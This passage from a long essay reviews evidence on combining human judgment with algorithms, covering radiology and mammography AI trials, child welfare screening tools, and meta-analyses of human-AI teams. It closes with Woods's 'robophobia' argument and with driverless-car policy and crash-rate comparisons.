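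A doctor who gives the algorithm's evidence too little weight still gains from it, because she moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting, or treating that evidence as independent of her own, can move her in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it pointed doctors the wrong way in 22.5 per cent of assessments, where the algorithm's help made estimates worse by 4.2 percentage points on average. In another 25.1 per cent, it pointed them the right way without overstating the evidence, and estimates improved by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4 per cent, it pointed them the right way but overstated the evidence, and estimates got worse by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often each case occurred, these effects almost cancel out.

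By this measure the radiologists gave their own judgment too much weight, but simply telling them to trust the algorithm more could backfire. In the hypothetical case, a radiologist who gave the algorithm's evidence full weight and still double-counted it would end up above 70 per cent. Her reluctance to use the algorithm partly offsets the double-counting.

The estimates assume that a radiologist's unaided probabilities reflect everything that both she and the algorithm detected in the image. Agarwal and colleagues also chose this part of the analysis after registering their plans, and their November 2025 working paper had not been peer reviewed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides some independent support for the finding of underuse. In that experiment, people also gave too little weight to the AI's advice, which was a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability.

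### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues used the algorithm's prediction for each case to calculate who should decide it: the algorithm, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They put a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated the algorithm as free. They inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

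For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in about 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the algorithm's output. Errors would do less harm overall under this division than if radiologists decided every case, and it would save $4.90 worth of radiologists' time per patient. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI".

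The recommendation depends on mistakes that people might learn to avoid. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, they should see the algorithm's output in most cases once a missed diagnosis was costly enough. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the algorithm would still decide 21 per cent of cases alone, because the radiologist would never disagree with it in those cases. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist who checks an X-ray for opacity might notice something else.

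Rules that require a person to decide after seeing an algorithm's advice would impose an arrangement that is seldom the best one by this calculation. They would not necessarily harm patients compared with current practice, since the algorithm's help made no difference on average. But patients would miss the improvement that a better division of work could bring.

### A second reader for mammograms

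Breast screening programmes have begun to divide work in a similar way. In standard double reading, two specialists examine every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or AI-supported screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. At least one radiologist therefore still read every scan, with AI support in detecting cancers.

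The AI-supported group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers without more false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round.

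Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published these results in January 2026.

| | Double reading | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

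ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12 per cent reduction. The margin of error runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the trial shows that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening is harder to attribute to chance.

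MASAI compared one or two radiologists with AI against two without it, which may partly explain why its results look so much better than those for chest X-rays. As well as advising the radiologists, the AI directed their attention to the riskiest scans. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from this sorting and how much from the help with detection, or what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

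Results from other countries are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling slightly fewer women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study was a randomised trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of literature up to 2025, advises caution about before-and-after comparisons and notes that only one randomised trial, in one country with one AI system, had shown higher detection. It estimates that the accuracy of AI alone at a new site could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 on the scale used for the chest X-rays, so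 each programme needs to test its own system.

### When people overrule the second reader

In Britain, two people read each mammogram and others settle disagreements, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to recall the woman. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI in past scans from two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated as they would in their clinics. Several of the researchers work for Google.

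| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers flagged after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Women without cancer cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The study followed 45,602 women for 39 months. Its percentages for cancers look low because they include cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round three years later, many of which no reader could have been expected to see. Replacing the second reader reduced the number of readings by 46 per cent, after allowing for scans the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, but Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40 per cent if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

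The AI's advantage in finding cancers largely disappeared at arbitration. Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32 per cent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. Afterwards, only 9 per cent remained flagged. Altogether, the arbitrators overruled the AI's decisions to recall 93 women who had cancer or developed it during the follow-up.

The arbitrators also prevented many needless recalls, so the missed cancers alone don't show that human judgment got too much weight. The percentages imply that arbitration in the AI group cancelled about 3,900 recalls of women without cancer and about 117 of women with it, or 33 to 1. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. Some of the AI's correct recalls were right by luck. The researchers could locate the cancer in 84 of the women whose recalls were wrongly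 cancelled, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and those cases are the best argument for trusting it more.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the same replacement with the same Google system and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7 per cent. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found no significant rise. An AI's early warnings are of little use if arbitrators cannot tell the correct ones from the many false ones. The two studies used different samples, so arbitration may not account for the whole difference, but a hospital that relied on the simulation could expect too much.

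### Language models and written cases

Doctors who consult a language model about a written case also share its evidence, since both read the same text. The best-known trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The margin of error on the adjusted difference between the two groups ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4.

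The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

Newer trials give a more favourable picture of doctors who use AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. Those with AI made their own assessment, and the AI made one independently. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point.

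| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with traditional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their assessment before seeing the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both ways of using the AI clearly beat traditional resources. The AI alone scored highest, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show whether the clinicians made the AI's answers better or worse.

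The synthesis may have helped by showing clinicians where the AI's opinion differed from their own. But the trial did not compare the synthesis with ordinary access to the same model, so the benefit may have come from the model itself. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) offers better evidence that presentation matters. Doctors who diagnosed radiology cases with a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either difference could be due to chance, but the format of the advice had a large effect across the whole experiment.

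The 2024 result is therefore out of date as evidence that language models do not help doctors. The 2024 study also found that assisted doctors did not outperform the model alone, and the 2025 results agree.

### What a prepared case leaves out

The main objection to these comparisons is that a written case begins after much of a doctor's work is done. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. A woman with chest pain may not mention her recent long flight unless her doctor asks, but in a written case the flight is in the second line. Diagnosing such cases well shows that a model can weigh the facts but doesn't show that it could have obtained them. The chest X-ray experiment supports this objection, because radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which someone had to collect.

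Diagnosis is also only part of the decision. Two patients with the same disease may reasonably choose different treatments because one fears surgery and the other cannot take time off for repeated hospital visits. Diagnostic accuracy scores do not measure how well a doctor helps patients choose.

Some newer studies come closer to practice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) gave 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, complex cases with open-ended questions and more than one type of data, but the cases were still prepared in advance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested AI support during the consultation itself, when doctors still have to gather information. That answers part of the objection, although the decisions did not affect real patients.

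*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with more advanced AI agents designed to help patients prepare for an appointment. The participants were real patients who used Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026. Such agents might bring out facts that a hurried doctor would miss, but the study was designed to test how well patients prepared, not whether doctors made better decisions with AI.

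The screening studies avoid much of the objection because they measured cancers in real women, which was possible partly because reading a mammogram involves no conversation with the patient. Their results are a good guide to how a hospital should organise mammogram reading, but weak evidence about whether a family doctor should defer to a language model.

Most trials also provide little evidence about how doctors change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed this. With practice, a radiologist might learn when to distrust an algorithm, or might stop examining scans carefully and become worse at reading them unaided. Wang and Baiocchi propose introducing the tool to different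 doctors at different times and later withdrawing it from some of them, so that a hospital could measure both the effect of habit and any loss of skill.

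## When the human knows something the algorithm does not

Many officials learn things about a case that no formula includes, unlike radiologists, who share most of the algorithm's evidence. Meehl's 1954 book gives the classic example of when to ignore a formula. In it, an equation based on a professor's age, subject and introversion puts the chance that he will go to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with 90 per cent. Psychologists now use "broken leg" to mean any rare, decisive fact that a formula omits.

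### Real and imagined broken legs

The exception is consistent with the mathematics that favours formulas. Ninety per cent is the best prediction for someone who has only the recorded facts, but someone who knows about the broken leg can put the professor in a much smaller group, whose rate is close to zero. The designer of the equation could hardly have included broken legs, because few past cases would have involved one, and many other mishaps also keep people at home.

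A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone from an evening out. Many exceptions people claim in practice lack these qualities. A parole officer may sense that a prisoner has reformed, but cannot check that impression and probably doesn't know how many prisoners who gave the same impression went on to reoffend.

Mistaken exceptions quickly cancel the benefit of real ones. Suppose the equation gives each of 1,000 professors a 90 per cent chance of going, so it predicts that all of them will go and is wrong about 100. Ten of those 100 have broken legs. An observer who overrides the prediction only for those ten cuts the errors to 90. Now suppose she also overrides it for 40 professors who look tired, although this has no bearing on whether they go. About 36 of the 40 will go anyway, so she ends up with about 123 errors, more than the equation made alone. Overriding the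 prediction for 13 tired professors would be enough to cancel the gain from all ten broken legs.

Such exceptions are easy to find because every case has something unusual about it, like the missing telephone numbers that misled some bail judges. People may also remember one exception that proved right more easily than several that proved wrong, especially if nobody keeps count.

### A computer fault in Allegheny County

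*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how child abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a computer fault caused some of the scores they saw to be wrong. Showing professionals wrong scores without telling them would be an ideal way to test whether they recognise real exceptions, but researchers could not ethically do this on purpose with reports of child abuse.

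These staff, known as screeners, decide which reports the county will investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. At the time, two models estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home or reported again, and screeners saw the highest score either model gave any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more made the case a "mandatory" investigation, although a screener could close it with a supervisor's approval.

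The fault caused database queries to return zeros for some facts, so the tool could treat a family with a long record as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct data and found that most were still right or nearly right.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of families for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. They followed 66 per cent of the mandatory labels overall, but only 57 per cent of those the tool had attached by mistake. Among families who should have had the label, the investigation rate was about the same however low the displayed score was.

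Screeners could do this because they knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family in the county's data system, which still had the correct values for the facts the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after the tool is in place will do as well.

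The study shows that screeners had useful evidence of their own, but it does not show that they noticed anything wrong with the scores. A screener who ignored the displayed score and read the file would also have picked out the families whose risk was underestimated, because the file showed their higher risk. Screeners did not ignore the tool entirely. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of the families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58 per cent of comparable families before. But they seem to have compensated for the fault case by case without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score.

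Screeners also compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. When the tool overestimated a family's risk, they clearly adjusted for it only when the score was in the highest range.

In this study, a score is wrong mainly if it differs from the corrected score, which could itself misjudge what would happen to a child. Investigators' decisions provide some other evidence. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15 whom screeners sent for investigation, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. But the investigators belonged to the same child welfare system and may have relied on the same records.

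Part of the screeners' advantage came by accident, from faulty queries. Once the county repaired them, the tool also used the family's correct history, and screeners could mainly add what they had learned from the call.

Later evidence from the county is mixed. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool changed which children were investigated without raising the share investigated, and that more of the investigated children turned out to need help. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a commentary, describes an evaluation that found a slight drop in the number of children whom staff correctly decided not to investigate.

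The tool also sets defaults, as the county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The tool selects an investigation for high-risk reports, and no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either selection and regularly do.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* gives some support to defaults of this kind. It compares children just above the threshold at which an investigation becomes the default with children just below it. Those above had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. The default probably explains the difference, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike. This suggests that investigations help children near the threshold. It doesn't show that a tool chooses better than screeners,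 because an extra investigation might have helped whichever family received it.

### A trial in Colorado

None of these studies assigned a tool at random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The county's tool was similar to Allegheny's and used past records to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they could see scores only for a randomly chosen set of families. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigated.

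The Colorado tool did not use the current allegation. A child with no history would score low even if a caller had clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child might score high because of a long history, even though the new complaint did not amount to abuse or neglect. Meehl's example concerns a rare fact, but the Colorado tool lacked an important fact in every case, so workers could add something without a special talent for spotting exceptions.

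Children whose team could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, though a difference that large would occur about 7 times in 100 if the tool had no effect. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small improvement that is slightly harder to attribute to chance. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no significant effect on removals or further reports.

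The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of children whether or not they had the tool, and seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. By the measure used in the advice experiments, their weight on advice would have been roughly zero. But teams with the tool chose different children, and investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children those teams sent to them, compared with 6 per cent for teams without it.

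The teams' notes suggest why the tool helped. When they had it, workers more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something in the family was new. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current complaint. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. The trial cannot rule out that any reminder to think about the family's history would have worked as well.

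One test of the teams' overrides is what happened to children who scored 20, the maximum, but whom teams chose not to investigate. When teams didn't have the tool, these children later had much worse hospital records than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When teams had the tool, the gap was only 0.1. So teams that saw a 20 and still closed the case seem generally to have had good reasons, although this difference, too, could arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

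For legal and practical reasons, no group of children in the trial was assigned to the tool alone. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. The teams with the tool did better than the simulated rule, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tool helped people than that people improved on the tool.

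Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information out of an algorithm can help the people who use it, because they know what they are there to contribute. This may keep staff attentive, but an agency that withholds useful information from a tool should also test a version that has it, because withholding the information is what gives staff their advantage over the tool.

The workers' own knowledge also affected racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Allegheny County, the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. But *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that giving workers the tool reduced the disparities between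 Black and white children in investigations and removals. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool.

The two findings are compatible because one compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with workers who don't have it. Colorado's results look similar. Seeing the scores reduced the teams' tendency to investigate low-risk Black children more often than other low-risk children. In a simulation, following the tool alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so the size of the reduction for Black children is very uncertain.

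### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from multiple fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues put on one scale by dividing each difference in average performance by the standard deviation. A positive number means that the combination did better.

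| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came from tasks where the AI was better than the people. A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, as most human-in-the-loop rules require.

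One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for different tasks. In both tasks below, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time. The last column shows the calculated share of cases in which at least one of the human and the AI would be right if their errors were independent. Someone who always knew which to trust would reach that figure.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
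|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

Participants who chose at random between their own answer and the AI's would have scored between the two. The hotel review result therefore requires no skill in deciding when to trust the AI, but the bird result does because it is higher than either score alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves. The participants had no private information about the birds, so a person can also improve accuracy through a skill that the algorithm lacks.

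The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison with the better of the two is also a little harsh, because whichever scored higher in an experiment may have been lucky, and an employer often doesn't know beforehand which will be better. But the experiments undermine the idea that adding a person to an accurate system can only help.

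Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using a largely new set of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the eight experiments with the most outlying results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

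The update gives less support to the finding that human-AI combinations do well when the human is stronger. In the newer experiments, AI greatly improved people's performance when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. Results were better when the human and the AI handled separate parts of a task, but that comparison was exploratory, and the divided tasks may have differed in other ways.

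### Checking what a reviewer adds

A reviewer can make an accurate tool more accurate only if she has information or a skill that the tool lacks and can tell when it matters. She probably also needs feedback on her overrides, or she may keep acting on unreliable reasons. Suppose a housing benefit office uses a tool that estimates each claimant's chance of being eligible and recommends refusal below 50 per cent. A caseworker telephones every claimant and may override the recommendation. The office can check her contribution more easily than a court could, because it can thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, including those she refused, and find out who was eligible.

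To test for private information, the office takes 300 claims to which the tool gave a 20 per cent chance of eligibility. After telephoning the claimants, but without seeing the tool's estimate, the caseworker marks 60 as probably eligible and 240 as probably not. The investigation finds that 36 of the 60 (60 per cent) and 24 of the 240 (10 per cent) were eligible. She therefore learns something from the calls that the tool's estimate leaves out. If the rate had been about 20 per cent in both groups, the calls would have added nothing for claims like these.

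Even when she can override the recommendation, she may still use the information badly. The office gives her another 300 claims with the same estimate, shows her the recommendation to refuse, and asks her to record a reason for each override. She approves 80 of them.

| Reason for approving the claim | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant sent a document after the tool made its estimate | 27 | 3 |
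| The claimant sounded honest | 9 | 41 |

The tool alone would have wrongly refused 60 of the 300. With her overrides, the office made 68 errors, because she corrected 36 and added 44. If she had approved only the claims with new documents, the office would have made 36 errors. A new document is like a broken leg. Sounding honest is more like a professor's tired face, because 18 per cent of the claimants who sounded honest were eligible, about the same as in the whole group.

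Even if the office considered a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval, overriding the algorithm because a claimant sounded honest would do more harm than good. The office should repeat the test on new claims before changing its rules, because a reason for overriding can look reliable by chance.

To test whether feedback helps, the office could randomly choose half its caseworkers and send them a monthly summary of how their overrides turned out. The summary should also include mistaken refusals they accepted, so that they learn about the exceptions they missed. If 60 per cent of this group's overrides are right after six months, compared with 45 per cent in the other group, the summaries are probably worth continuing, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. A summary of many claims may also be safer than feedback after each one, which made predictions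 worse in Green and Chen's experiment.

This would be harder for a child protection hotline, because its staff may never learn what happened to a family that was not investigated. Hospital records like those in the Colorado trial could show some of these outcomes, though they miss harm that never leads to a hospital visit.

The benefit office should also ask why the tool lacks the late documents. If the office reran the tool whenever a document arrived, it could correct many of those refusals without waiting for a caseworker to notice them. Caseworkers' overrides would then matter mainly for facts too unusual to have a place on the form.

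## Whether policy favours human deciders too much

A benefit office can measure what its caseworkers add to its tool, but most human-in-the-loop requirements apply whatever such a test would show. Critics charge that policy therefore favours human deciders too much. For any one kind of decision, their argument runs:

1. The algorithm alone makes better decisions than the algorithm together with the human whom the rule requires.
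2. The human's other benefits, such as accountability, do not make up for the loss.
3. So a rule that requires the human gives human input too much weight.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the argument depends on the evidence for them in each field. The rule keeps both the algorithm and the person, so an experiment in which an algorithm beats unaided people is not enough to establish the first premise. The bail records from the mid-Atlantic city support it, since most judges there did worse than the tool when they overruled it. The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment is evidence against it, and the Colorado child welfare trial is inconclusive.

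Critics can also argue that a human-review requirement is excessive without showing that it makes decisions less accurate. A reviewer who changes nothing still takes time and draws a salary, and the requirement is excessive if the other benefits of having her review decisions are worth less than that time and money.

### Woods's five forms of bias

Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that people are biased against robots in most of public life. He counts any nonhuman decider as a robot, including software. He argues that people hold machines to standards they do not apply to each other, and that this leads to crashes, missed diagnoses and needless jailings.

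One way to favour human deciders is to hold algorithms to a higher standard of performance. In 2018 Reuters reported that a recruitment tool at Amazon kept recommending men over women for engineering jobs, and Amazon carried on with human screeners. Woods found nothing in the coverage to suggest that the tool was worse than the people it was meant to replace. Another way is to hold algorithms to a higher standard of process. Critics want algorithms to explain their results, although officials refuse visas and courts issue summary orders without giving reasons.

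People also judge machines more harshly for the same conduct. In one survey, judges assigned more responsibility to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, and awarded the injured person more money. Another form is distrust, as when a passenger gets into a stranger's car without a thought but hesitates if the driver's seat is empty. The fifth form is giving priority to human decisions because humans make them. Woods's main example is the human-in-the-loop requirement, which the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, included in its ethical guidelines for AI in 2017.

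Only some of this concerns the law, and some of the double standards can be defended. Woods accepts that a stricter standard can make sense for a machine whose performance nobody has measured. The reports about Amazon's tool did not show that it was fairer than the human screeners. Woods's sources conflict on whether people judge machines more harshly, since he also cites research in which some people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for the same crash. Treating every human-in-the-loop rule as evidence of bias assumes what he needs to show, because requiring a reviewer who improves the decisions is not biased.

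Woods is more persuasive when he argues that policymakers should compare the machine with whatever would otherwise make the decision. He suggests switching the default, so that a hospital or court would use the machine unless someone made a case for a human, and he considers banning humans from the loop where they cancel the machine's advantage. He accepts, though, that policymakers might reasonably reject a machine that helps people overall but harms a disadvantaged group, or one that gives its owner too much power. He also thinks an algorithm is the wrong choice if nobody is willing to say what it should maximise.

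### How large the human shortfall is

Cass Sunstein makes a more measured case for algorithms in *The use of algorithms in society* (2024). He argues that they can avoid human biases, such as that of a doctor who has just seen a rare disease and may look for it too eagerly in the next patient. Algorithms can have biases of their own, but they avoid noise because they give the same answer to the same facts.

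Sunstein is careful not to overstate the advantage of formulas. In the median study he cites, formulas were right 73 per cent of the time and clinicians 68 per cent. Over a million cases, the formula would make 50,000 fewer mistakes. For any one person, though, it raises the chance of a correct decision by only five percentage points, and someone might reasonably give that up to deal with a human.

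For some outcomes, algorithms have hardly any advantage that would be lost by leaving the decision to a human. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict how the family would be doing when the child was fifteen. None of the teams predicted well. For single events, such as whether the child's main carer had lost a job, the models were only slightly better than random guessing. Their predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

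A welfare agency that relied on such a model would treat similar families alike, but it would give them the same poor forecast. The first premise of the charge therefore has little support here.

### A reversal test

Jason Collins looks for double standards by swapping the roles of humans and algorithms in his satire *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, published in Behavioral Scientist. In its imagined world, algorithms have always made society's decisions, and organisations are starting to hand those decisions to a promising but risky technology, the human brain. Collins applies to human decisions four principles of the kind people usually apply to AI: avoid bias, be transparent, be consistent and meet scientific standards.

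Humans do badly on all four. They treat people differently because of race, sex and age. Their explanations are also unreliable. One patient, whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, pointed to a picture of a shovel after his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His left hemisphere, which handles speech, had seen only a chicken's claw, and he explained at once that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Humans are also inconsistent. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

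The satire raises the question of whether supporters of any human-in-the-loop rule would accept the same rule in reverse, so that no human decision took effect until an algorithm had approved it. Under the reversed rule, a judge could not jail a defendant unless the risk tool also recommended it, and a doctor could not send a patient home unless the diagnostic software did.

Many people would refuse to let a tool overrule a human, and their reasons matter. Some would say that the tool would overturn good decisions along with bad ones, though human reviewers do this too. If reducing errors is the only aim, giving the tool the last word often works better. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the accuracy in Sunstein's median study, a clinician who has the last word and always follows her own opinion gets 680 decisions right, compared with 730 if the formula has the last word. Anyone who defends human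 review as a way of catching errors has more reason in this case to let the formula check the clinician.

Others would say that an algorithm cannot answer for a decision, or that a machine should not sit in judgment on a citizen. These reasons pass the reversal test because they rest on a difference between people and machines. But supporters of the rule must then defend it on grounds of accountability or dignity, and they need evidence to claim that it also improves accuracy. Familiarity is a weaker reason. Courts know the usual failings of judges and may know little about those of a new tool, but this justifies caution only until they have had time to measure the tool's failings.

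Lawmakers in some fields have already accepted a version of the reversed rule. The European Union requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking, which lets software brake when the driver has not. The software can only stop the car, much as California's doctors can only reverse an insurer's refusals. A needless stop usually does less harm than a collision.

### Driverless cars and their monitors

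Driving is a good test of the charge, because people largely agree that fewer crashes are better and because a city has just tried to require a human. On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted 7 to 6 to require every driverless ride-hailing car to carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within immediate reach of the steering, brakes and accelerator. No other American city requires this, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, called the rule a de facto ban. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and two weeks later the council failed to override him, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports.

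A human monitor does not guarantee safety, because the monitor can fail along with the software. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area, and the test driver behind the wheel did not intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact. This conflicts with an early police statement, repeated by Woods, that no driver could have avoided the crash.

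Arizona's governor then stopped Uber's tests. Woods contrasts this with the 1,010 people who died that year in crashes involving human drivers in Arizona, about whom the governor made no special announcement. But comparing total deaths ignores how far each group drove. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one death for every 80 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven only a few million. One death is too few to establish a rate, but it gave the governor no reason to think the cars were safer than human drivers, so stopping the tests looks reasonable given what he knew.

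Woods's evidence that automated cars are safer came from Tesla. In 2018 the company reported one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with its driver assistance switched on. Woods compared this with a federal figure of one crash for every 492,000 miles nationwide, a rate almost seven times as high. Much better data are now available. Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (2026), using data from 2021 to 2024.

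| Who published the automated figure | What it counts | Automated, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (2018), with a person driving | Accidents and "crash-like events" | 0.30 | 2.03 |
| IIHS, on Waymo | Crashes people would normally report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

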